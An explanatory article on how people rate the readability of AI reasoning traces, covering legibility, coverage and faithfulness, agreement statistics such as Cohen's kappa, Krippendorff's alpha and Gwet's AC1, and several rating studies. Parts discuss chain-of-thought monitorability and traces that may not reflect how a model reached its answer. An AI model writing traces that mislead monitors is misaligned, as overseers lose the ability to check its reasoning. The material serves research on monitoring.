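# Human ratings of the readability of AI reasoning traces, and how far raters agree

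## What readability ratings of reasoning traces measure

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer. Researchers call that working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. A readability rating is a person's judgment of how easy a trace is to read or follow, given either as a score or as a choice between two traces. Researchers collect these ratings because a trace is of little use to people who can't follow it. A user can search a trace for the step where an answer went wrong, and a developer can watch it for signs that a model is about to misbehave.

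Suppose a user asks what two adults and three children pay at a museum that charges adults 18 euros and children half. The trace might read:

> Two adults, 36. Children half, so 9 each, 27 for three. Wait, do small children get in free? Nothing about that in the question. Half price for all of them. 36 + 27 = 63.

The user would then see the answer, 63 euros. Traces for hard problems run much longer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected traces from twelve models and found average lengths between 686 and 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words).

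### Why readability came into question

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text that led to correct ones more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a trace that people can't follow gets the same reward as a clear one if both reach the right answer.

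An early case is R1-Zero, a model that *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described in January 2025. Its reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between a pair of tags. The company deliberately put no other constraint on the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. In one trace, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" in the middle of an algebra problem.

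DeepSeek-AI began training the successor, R1, on thousands of examples in a conversational style, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. The text became more readable, but performance fell slightly. Because the reward only counts words, a trace written entirely in English can still leave out much of the argument. When DeepSeek-AI later trained R1 for helpfulness, it scored only the final summary, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

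### Five questions inside one rating

"Easy to read" can mean several things. Take a shop that cuts the price of a 50-euro coat by 20% and then takes a further 10% off the reduced price. To work out what the customer pays, a model might write:

> 20% off 50 leaves 40. Another 10% makes 30% off in total. So the customer pays 36.

The answer is right. A reader who goes through the trace with five different questions in mind gets five different results.

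| Question | Name of the target | Answer for the coat trace |
|---|---|---|
| Can I read the sentences? | Readability in the narrow sense | Yes. They are short and plain. |
| Can I follow the argument? | Legibility | Mostly. Each line is clear, but 30% off 50 would leave 35. |
| Is anything missing? | Coverage | Yes: 10% of 40 is 4, and 40 minus 4 is 36. |
| Is it correct? | Correctness | The answer is. The middle line is not, since the total discount is 28%. |
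| Does it show how the model worked? | Faithfulness | Probably not in full, because 36 does not come from the line before it. The text alone cannot settle the matter. |

Two raters could honestly score this trace differently, one giving it five out of five for its plain sentences and the other giving it two because a step is missing.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility from coverage. A trace is legible if a person with the user's language skills can follow it, even where the reasoning is confused or wrong. It has full coverage if someone with the user's expertise could reach the model's answer from it without adding any non-trivial step. They put these definitions into instructions for an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts in place of a human), along with examples scored from 0 to 4. All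 the examples concern the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German, in reply to a question in English, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace consisting only of the statement that the square root of 25 is 5 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. A third trace works out the correct length of 5, then applies a non-existent "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92. It scores 4 on both measures because the final answer is still 5 and the trace includes the reasoning behind it. A person asked only to rate how "clear" that trace is might well give it a lower score.

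The correctness of a trace should also be judged separately from the correctness of its answer, because either can be wrong without the other. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models on question-answering tasks with traces built by rule, so that a program could check each step. Some models learned from correct traces and others from deliberately wrong ones, but every trace was paired with the right answer. One question asked where a man had worked while he was also employed at a certain university in 1965 and 1966. A model trained on wrong traces cited a job he had held at an air force college in 1959, and then named the correct employer, a museum. On that dataset, one of the models answered 63.9% of questions correctly after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones, although the order reversed on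 another dataset. These results show that a right answer is poor evidence that the trace before it is correct. They are little guide to how often a large commercial model gives a right answer after a wrong trace, because the models tested had only one to two billion parameters and were trained on artificial traces.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the five for a reader to judge because it concerns a process the reader cannot see, so researchers test it by experiment. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace off after each token, forced the model to answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer at that point with the probability after the full trace. They call the average difference the causal importance of the reasoning. It measures whether the answer depends on the trace, which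 is one part of faithfulness. If the answer is already as likely after a few words as at the end, the rest of the text made no difference to it.

Yu and colleagues also use a second measure, sufficiency, which comes closer to coverage. They delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another language model, once with the original question and once without. If both versions lead to the same answer, the trace counts as sufficient. They point out that the test is lenient, because a trace can pass with steps missing. A low score is more informative and suggests that the text is too vague to check.

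A trace can be sufficient without being causally important, or the reverse. A model may write a tidy derivation that had no influence on its answer, or it may depend heavily on notes too sketchy for anyone else to use. Training on answers alone did not guarantee either property. Yu and colleagues found that across 40 puzzle tasks, causal importance fell on 19 and sufficiency on 17 as a three-billion-parameter model learned. On a matrix task, the model's accuracy could improve while its traces shrank to rough plans, whereas on a geometry task the traces gained concrete calculations. Both measures rose reliably wherever accuracy went up by more than 50 points. The declines probably occurred because the model could solve many of the puzzles without writing anything out, and training with no trace worked about as well on the tasks where both measures ended low. Emmons and colleagues restrict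 their measurements to difficult problems because on an easy one the trace may be a rationalization after the fact.

### One word for many criteria

Confusion over what "readable" means is older than reasoning models. Researchers in natural language generation, the field that builds systems for producing text, have asked people to rate output for decades. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from the field's main specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. They counted 478 evaluations under 204 names. After comparing definitions, questions and instructions, they judged that the names stood for 71 distinct criteria.

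Authors also used "readability" for ten different criteria or combinations of criteria, including fluency, usefulness for a task, and a blend of readability with understandability. They used "fluency" for fifteen. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria, and for 311 of the 478 evaluations Howcroft and colleagues could not find the question the raters answered. In fifty cases the question mixed two or more criteria, so each rater had to decide how much weight to give each one.

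The exact counts may be unreliable. In a trial on ten papers, nine annotators working separately agreed on the underlying criterion only slightly more than chance would predict (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the team revised its guidelines once more before the final round. Still, if specialists with access to the whole paper struggle to tell what an evaluation measured, an ordinary reader of its results is unlikely to be able to tell.

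Later work has tried to fix the vocabulary. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, list 111 criteria, several of which bear on traces:

- Readability is ease of reading in the sense of school reading ages, which common words and short, simple sentences improve.
- Fluency is how well a text flows. Very short sentences of repetitive build would do well on readability and badly here.
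- Coherence is how well the content hangs together.
- Understandability is whether a reader can understand the text at all, and researchers commonly test it with comprehension questions.
- Clarity sets a higher bar, that the reader can understand the text easily.

Even this list departs from its predecessor, in which Howcroft and colleagues defined a readable text as one that the reader need not look back over. The difference matters for traces because a page of remarks that each begin with "wait" may use short words and sentences but still make the reader return to the top repeatedly.

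Researchers have been slow to adopt standard names for evaluation criteria. Four years after the 2020 survey, Belz, Mille and colleagues reported in *QCET* that researchers still used widely different names and definitions. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and had to sort the criteria into an extended version of the same taxonomy before they could compare them. They also found that the share of papers with any human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. The share using LLM judges had risen to 46% in 2025, but only 16% of that year's papers checked such a judge against people.

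Research on reasoning traces also uses terms inconsistently. Bhambri and colleagues asked participants about the statement that there were "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps" and counted it as a measure of faithfulness, whereas Emmons and colleagues would call it coverage. Roytburg and colleagues found one group that defined "legibility" by how well a weak checker can catch bad answers, and another that looked for meaningless text. They added their own definition, based on whether a weaker model can finish the problem when given part of the trace. The results of two studies on "legibility" may therefore not be comparable.

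### Reliability and validity

A rating's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. A rating is reliable if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same score. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which for a trace usually means whether people understood it.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, take both ideas from educational testing. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, which might come from a tired rater or a generous one. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences:

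reliability = variance of T / variance of X = 1 − (variance of E / variance of X)

If 40% of the variance in a set of clarity scores is random error, their reliability is 0.6. Random errors cancel out over repeated measurements, so a researcher can raise reliability by averaging scores from more raters.

Reliable ratings can still be invalid because systematic error does not average out across raters. If a hundred people skim the coat trace and all give it top marks for clarity because its sentences are short, they agree perfectly, but none of them has noticed the missing step. Adding another hundred raters who skim in the same way would not correct the error.

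A question can target the right property and still get unreliable answers. "Could you have reached the answer from this text alone?" is directly about coverage, but people who differ in arithmetic skill will answer it differently. Such noise limits validity because, as Xiao and colleagues explain, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If clarity ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and a comprehension test has a reliability of 0.8, the highest possible correlation is √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if clarity and comprehension were the same thing. A weak correlation between readers' ratings and their test scores may therefore come partly from noise in the ratings.

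According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, general or vague criteria can lead to low agreement between raters, but precise instructions take more effort to prepare and apply. Xiao and colleagues describe a check for ratings that blur several qualities together. Two raters' scores for the same quality should correlate much more strongly than one rater's scores for two unrelated qualities. If a rater's scores for clarity and completeness rise and fall together whatever the trace, they probably reflect a general impression. Xiao and colleagues found signs of this blurring in human ratings of machine-written summaries.

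### Raw traces and summaries

Raters need access to a trace to judge its readability, and they often don't have it. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the companies' APIs supply only summaries of the reasoning. Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, could score the internal traces of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, but they could include other companies' models only if they could obtain the traces.

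Ratings of a summary's readability don't measure the readability of the trace it summarizes. Participants in the study by Bhambri and colleagues rated summaries of R1's traces as easier to follow than the traces themselves. A summary may do very well on the first two of the five questions but make the fifth harder to answer, because the reader has to trust both that the trace reflects the model's working and that the summary reflects the trace. Outside researchers who want ratings of raw traces have to rely mainly on open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen series, and results from these models may not hold for the closed models that many people use.

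## How agreement between raters is calculated

When two or more people rate the same traces, researchers usually report how closely the ratings match as a single number. Several formulas are in use, and they can give very different results for the same ratings. For one set of a hundred pairs of labels, one common formula gives 0.23 and another gives 0.89.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

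Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, each label 100 traces as readable or unreadable.

| | Ben: readable | Ben: unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: readable | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Ana: unreadable | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

If two raters agree on 90 of 100 traces, percent agreement is 90%. With more than two raters, researchers calculate the share of rater pairs that agree on each trace, then average those shares across all traces. If four out of five raters call a trace readable, six of the ten pairs agree.

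Percent agreement is easy to understand, but raters who pay no attention can score well on it. Ana and Ben each call 93% of the traces readable. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would say "readable" for 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the traces and both would say "unreadable" for 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%. They would agree on 87% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

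κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

For Ana and Ben, κ = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Now suppose the traces are more mixed. Ana and Ben both call 45 of them readable and both call another 45 unreadable. They disagree on the other ten as before, with each rater calling five of them readable. Agreement is still 90%, but each rater now uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

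### Ordered scales

On a five-point scale, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Cohen introduced it in 1968, according to Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*. One way to write it is

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

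Two identical ratings have a weight of 0. With linear weights, the weight of a disagreement is the number of steps between the two ratings. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a gap of three steps counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

The choice of weights can change a weighted kappa a great deal, so the value is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the weights. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reprints the diagnoses of two neurologists who each sorted 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients (43%) and neighboring classes for another 64. Kappa for these diagnoses is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights, and 0.52 with quadratic weights.

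### Many raters and missing ratings

Both forms of kappa are for two raters who have rated everything. Studies of traces often work differently, with a pool of people who each rate some of the traces. Krippendorff's alpha suits that arrangement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it by disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

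The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between pairs of ratings of the same trace, weighted so that each trace counts in proportion to its number of ratings rather than its number of pairs. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between pairs drawn from all the ratings, regardless of trace. A trace with only one rating is excluded because that rating can't be paired with another of the same trace.

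The distance between two ratings depends on the type of scale. For unordered categories, it is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it is the ordinary difference. For ordered categories, it depends on how many ratings fall between the two categories, plus half of the ratings in each of the two. Neighboring categories are therefore farther apart when raters used them often than when they rarely used them.

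In Krippendorff's worked example, four observers judge twelve items on a five-value scale. Seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing and one item has only a single rating, which leaves 40 usable ratings. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

Alpha is also lower when the categories are lopsided. It is 0.24 for Ana and Ben's original labels, almost the same as kappa, and 0.80 for the evenly split labels.

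### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet thought that results like Ana and Ben's 0.23 showed a fault in the formula. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme case. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and they disagree on the other seven, so they never agree that it is absent. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but a statistic closely related to kappa is −0.03.

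Gwet's objection is to the way kappa estimates chance. It treats every rating as if it might have been random, whereas real raters are sure about most cases and guess at a few. When there are two categories and at least one rater guesses, the two will agree about half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they spread their labels, on the reasoning that a rater who guessed all the time would use both labels equally. If π is the average share of traces that the raters call readable, the estimated rate of guessing is 4π(1 − π). Half of that is chance agreement:

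AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2π(1 − π)

For Ana and Ben, g = 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.13, and AC1 = (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89. When they use the two labels equally often, g is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. With more than two categories, g is the sum of π(1 − π) over the categories, divided by one less than the number of categories. A related measure, AC2, gives partial credit on ordered scales.

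### When most traces are readable

Readability studies can easily produce labels like those in Ana and Ben's first set, because many traces are written in plain, grammatical sentences. The researchers may then report agreement as 90%, 0.23 or 0.89, depending on which measure they choose.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that the high figure is misleading. They point out that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent raters with the same habits would *disagree*. As labels become more lopsided, that rate falls and AC1 rises, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, each rater labels 90% of cases positive, and they never label the same case negative. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible with those proportions, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

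The same check shows that Ana and Ben, who read the traces, got an AC1 only slightly higher than random rating would give: 0.89 compared with 0.85. Two people who each called 93% of traces readable at random, without opening any, would agree 87% of the time, which gives the AC1 of 0.85.

Vach and Gerke don't claim that AC1 is useless. They leave open a role for it with a scale of its own.

Kappa also has a weakness here, because it depends on very few traces. If Ana and Ben had both called two of the disputed traces unreadable, agreement would have risen only from 90% to 92%, but kappa would have doubled to 0.46.

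The low kappa reflects a real disagreement about which traces are unreadable, since Ben confirmed only two of the seven that Ana called unreadable. The 90% figure is reassuring for a developer who wants to know whether a model's traces are mostly readable, but one who wants to find the unreadable traces can't rely on either rater. Researchers can print the full table of four counts in one line, which gives both developers the information they need. They can also include more hard traces in the sample, though the agreement figure then describes that sample and not the model's usual output.

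A recent check of model outputs shows how much a single coefficient can hide. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, a paper from November 2026, had three of its authors judge whether models' answers matched the reference answers. The task was correctness, not readability, but the arithmetic is the same. On 100 outputs that all three judged, the results were:

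| Pair of raters | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.0% | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 97.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The low kappa in the first row was mostly due to rater B. Lopsided categories are an unlikely explanation, because A and C judged the same outputs and reached a kappa of 0.90, as the second row shows. On the 16 outputs where A and B disagreed, C sided with A on 14 and with B on one. Among outputs that two automatic scorers had both marked wrong, B called 12 of 27 correct, compared with 1 of 23 for A and none of 26 for C. An AC1 of 0.82 alone would have given Ariel and colleagues little reason to look for this problem. They used C's verdicts in place of B's on the outputs that A had not judged.

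### The intraclass correlation

Researchers who treat ratings as numbers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is an estimate of reliability as defined earlier, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between traces:

ICC = variance between traces / (variance between traces + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The variance between raters comes from some people being more generous than others. If researchers leave it out of the formula, they get an ICC for consistency instead of absolute agreement. Suppose Ana gives three traces 2, 3 and 4, and Ben gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ICC for consistency is 1 because they put the traces in the same order with the same gaps, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67 because Ben's ratings are always a point higher. Consistency is enough for ranking traces if the same people rated all of them. Absolute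 agreement matters if different people rate different traces, since a trace could score higher just because Ben rated it.

Landis and Koch note that kappa is directly analogous to the ICC, which helps explain Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.23. If nearly all the traces are readable, they differ little in true readability, so even modest rater error makes up most of the variation in the ratings.

| Measure | Suitable ratings | Raters | Missing ratings |
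|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Yes/no labels, categories | Two or more | Researchers can skip incomplete pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes/no labels, unordered categories | Two | Needs both ratings of each trace |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scales | Two | Needs both ratings of each trace |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All types, with a matching distance | Two or more | Allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Yes/no labels, unordered categories | Two or more | Basic formula needs equal numbers of ratings |
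| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more | Basic formulas need a complete set |

Krippendorff's alpha with the ordinal distance is the natural choice when each rater in a large pool scores a few traces on a five-point scale.

### Averaging over several raters

A study can have unreliable raters and still produce reliable scores, provided that it averages enough of them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters when a single rater's reliability is r:

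reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability (r) is 0.3, true differences between traces make up 0.3 of the variance in that rater's scores, and error makes up the other 0.7. If three raters make unrelated errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a third, about 0.23, and leaves the true variance unchanged. The reliability of the average is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.23), or about 0.56. With nine raters it is 0.79, so reaching 0.8 takes ten. Another ten would add less than 0.1.

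Researchers need to say whether a reported reliability figure is for one rater or for the average of several. A study that reports 0.30 for one rater and another that reports 0.81 for the average of ten may have had equally reliable raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, which converts one figure to the other, assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are independent.

### Where the cut-offs come from

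Many papers translate a coefficient into a word, most often with the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

Landis and Koch called these bands "clearly arbitrary". They did not derive them from data, but offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. Researchers still use the labels almost fifty years later. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used "almost perfect" to describe the agreement between two people choosing the better of two reasoning traces.

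Krippendorff's usual thresholds are stricter. His textbook *Content Analysis* recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. These thresholds are also customary, and they come from a field where researchers sort texts and broadcasts into categories. His guide to computing alpha sets no minimum and says only that the value should be far from 0 and ideally 1.

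The same ratings can get a different agreement label depending on the measure used. The two neurologists' agreement was "fair" with plain kappa and "moderate" with quadratic weights. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), who include Gwet, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1, since it was made for kappa and AC1 usually comes out higher. Some researchers use a different scale for the ICC. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV in a Dutch Secure Youth Care Sample*, a study of risk assessments, counts anything below 0.50 as poor.

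*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. A reliability of 0.5 may be enough to compare the average clarity of two models over a thousand traces, because much of the error cancels out, but it would be too low to justify telling a user that a particular trace is clear.

### Error or real difference

Low agreement may mean that the raters were careless, that the instructions were vague, or that a trace is easy for one reader and hard for another. Researchers disagree about how far to treat differences between readers as error.

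The standard formulas mostly treat disagreement between raters as error. Gwet's derivation assumes that every item has a correct category and that a rater who isn't guessing picks it. In the ICC, any difference between readers' ratings of the same trace lowers reliability. Treating disagreement as error makes sense where a right answer exists, as it did for Ariel and colleagues, whose raters only had to compare an answer with a reference.

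Readability has no such reference, and it partly depends on the reader. A trace that skips a line of algebra may have full coverage for an engineer but not for a schoolchild, so their ratings ought to differ. In research on language data, supporters of an approach called perspectivism keep each person's label for reasons like this, instead of merging the labels into a majority vote. Averaging can do harm. If half the readers give a trace 5 and the other half give it 1, adding more raters will produce a stable score of 3 that matches neither group's experience.

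But researchers could also excuse almost any bad data as a "real difference" between raters. Without reference answers, rater B's verdicts might have seemed like a legitimate point of view.

When each person rates each trace once, the ratings can show whether one rater is generally more severe than another. For example, the Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of the 149 patients, and the New Orleans neurologist in 44. But if Ana rates a particular trace as harder to read than Ben does, a single pair of scores can't show whether she would do so again.

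Having the same people rate the same traces twice, with enough time in between to forget their first scores, helps separate lasting differences between readers from momentary noise. Suppose the ICC between different readers is 0.3. If the rest of the variance is noise, the ICC between a reader's first and second ratings will also be about 0.3. If that ICC is 0.75, lasting differences between readers account for 0.45 of the variance and noise for 0.25. Medical researchers already use this design. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, three readers judged scans of hip and knee prostheses, and the analysis compared each reader's first and second readings as well as the readers with one another.

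Repeat ratings show that a difference between raters is stable, but a rater who has misunderstood the question may misunderstand it the same way twice. Researchers can guard against this by recording raters' backgrounds beforehand and predicting who will find which traces hard. They can also test comprehension. If raters who call a trace unclear can't follow its argument, while those who call it clear can explain each step, the disagreement is probably a real difference between readers.

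## Studies that rate traces on a fixed scale

Researchers can measure readability by showing people one trace at a time and asking them to rate it with a number. Unlike choices between two traces, these ratings let researchers compare models whose traces no single rater has seen side by side. The comparison only works if a 4 means roughly the same thing to every rater, so the wording of the scale matters a lot.

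### Three scales and their wording

Emmons and colleagues wrote their legibility scale, which runs from 0 to 4, for an LLM judge. The judge has to decide whether the whole trace is in the language of the prompt and whether a "typical, unaided human" could follow it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*, wrote a readability scale from 0 to 5 for human specialists, who scored a model's reasoning about videos. The specialists had to judge the steps and ignore whether the final answer was correct. Both scales describe every level:

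| Level | Legibility (Emmons and colleagues) | Readability (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not used | Excellent: fluent, coherent and well structured, with nothing ambiguous or redundant |
| 4 | Totally understandable, and all in the prompt's language | Good: mostly clear, with minor language problems |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with an occasional difficult phrase | Fair: understandable, but with redundant steps, some unclear phrasing or minor inconsistencies |
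| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or the trace mixes languages | Poor: hard to follow because of its structure or transitions |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, or only a few parts in the prompt's language | Very poor: highly fragmented or repetitive |
| 0 | Gibberish, or entirely in another language | Unreadable: incoherent, severely ungrammatical or not meaningful reasoning |

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) gave participants six statements after each trace, such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they answered three questions from the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, about the mental demand, effort and frustration of the whole task.

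The same trace can score well on one scale and less well on another. In the museum trace, for example, a question about whether small children get in free interrupts the calculation of the price for five people. The trace would get full marks for legibility, since anyone who reads English can follow it. On the readability scale it might drop to 3 if the rater considers the question redundant. On the questionnaire it would probably lose a point or two, and only for predictability, because nobody could have guessed the question was coming.

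### Anchored levels

A level on a rating scale is anchored if the rater has a description or an example to compare a trace with. The questionnaire had labels only at the two ends of its scale, so participants had to decide for themselves what separated a 3 from a 4.

Examples can show a rater how to score traces that the scale's descriptions don't clearly cover. In another of the triangle examples that Emmons and colleagues gave their judge, the narrator swims in a lake and sees clouds shaped like the steps of the calculation, until a bird sings the number 5. Each sentence is grammatical and all the numbers are there, but the example gets 2 out of 4 for legibility because the reader may not realize that the trace is a calculation. A rater with only the descriptions might easily have given it a 3 or a 4.

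Some evidence suggests that including examples in rating instructions improves agreement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed more closely with people when the instructions included representative examples and context, and that complex criteria tended to lower agreement. These results compare people with models, so they don't show that examples would make human raters agree more with one another.

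Researchers can also anchor a scale by training the raters. In *RECAP* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, two of the authors and two outside reviewers first ranked the traces for five practice questions. Annotators could start work only if their own rankings matched these with a kappa of at least 0.70. Each annotator then saw three traces per question in random order, ranked them for coherence and rated each from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness. But a kappa based on five questions is very imprecise, and such a test favors people who already read traces as the researchers do, which is a drawback if the ratings are meant to represent ordinary users.

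Even when each level of a scale is clearly defined, the levels may not be evenly spaced. On the scale that Chen and colleagues used, moving from 2 to 3 makes a trace understandable, while moving from 4 to 5 only removes minor flaws, but averaging the ratings treats the two steps as equal.

### Scores near the ceiling

A scale has a ceiling effect when so many ratings are at or near the top that it can no longer distinguish good traces from better ones. Emmons and colleagues' legibility scores are a clear example. They collected traces from five models on hard questions, including AIME problems, and kept only those that led to correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the traces, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them again as a check. The averages below are percentages of the maximum score of 4.

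| Model that wrote the traces | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94% | 99.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81% | 99.72% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71% | 99.59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20% | 97.84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33% | 93.61% |

A score of 99.94% means that the judge deducted about one point for every 400 traces. For Qwen3 it deducted about one point for every nine, a visible difference, but the top three models are too close together to rank with any confidence. The choice of judge matters more than most of the differences between models. Switching to Flash lowered Qwen3's score by 3.7 points, while the best and worst models under Pro were only 2.6 points apart. Both judges put the five models in the same order, so the scores probably contain some real information, but the judges come from the same family of models and may score traces in similar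 ways.

Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences negligible. Their main aim was to set a baseline, not to rank models, so that developers would notice if a change in training or design made traces less legible. A steep decline from high scores would be noticeable, but a gradual one could go unnoticed because the top level covers everything from an exemplary solution to a long, winding trace that a patient reader can just about follow. By design, the scale does not penalize length or wrong turns.

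A model applies the rubric, which describes a human reader. Emmons and colleagues tested this judge on damaged traces rather than comparing its scores with those of a panel of people. They first took a chemistry solution that a person had judged clear and complete, and replaced its explanations with increasingly flowery or nonsensical language. They revised the judge's instructions until the scores came out as expected. They then damaged real traces on a larger scale, for example by rewriting them in an invented language or encoding them in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50%.

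So the judge can detect severe damage, but it is less clear whether people would find a trace easy to follow if the judge gave it a 4. A model can process thousands of words without tiring and may fill in a skipped step that would stop a human reader. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for coverage, where the judge's abilities implicitly determine which steps a trace can leave out and still get full marks.

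*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used this scale, again with a model as the judge, to compare training methods. Traces from the paper's own method averaged 94.1 out of 100. Compared with the original model, training for faithfulness alone raised the average by 1.5 points, and training for correctness alone lowered it by 2.1. The paper concludes that faithfulness training made traces clearer, but the 1.5-point gain is only 0.06 of a level on the original scale.

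Human ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale for reasons other than clarity. *Towards Empowering Consumers through Sentence-level Readability Scoring in German ESG Reports* (2026) asked crowdworkers how well they understood sentences from companies' environmental and social reports. The paper suggests that some may have avoided low ratings for fear of missing the follow-up questions and earning less. Researchers can remove that incentive by paying raters the same amount whatever rating they give.

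### One hundred readers of R1 traces

Developers often train small models on the traces of larger ones. Bhambri and colleagues wanted to know whether the traces that work best for training are also easy for people to follow. They recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and offered $12 an hour for a task they expected to take about 15 minutes. Most participants had a university degree.

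Each participant rated five examples. An example consisted of a list of facts about a person, a question about which jobs or offices that person had held at the same time, a model's answer and a trace. The five questions were the same for everyone, but each group of 25 people saw only one type of trace:

- **R1 traces** were DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning.
- **Summaries** were shorter versions of the R1 traces, which GPT-4o-mini had to keep under 100 words.
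- **Explanations** were accounts of the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the fact, with the R1 trace and answer in front of it.
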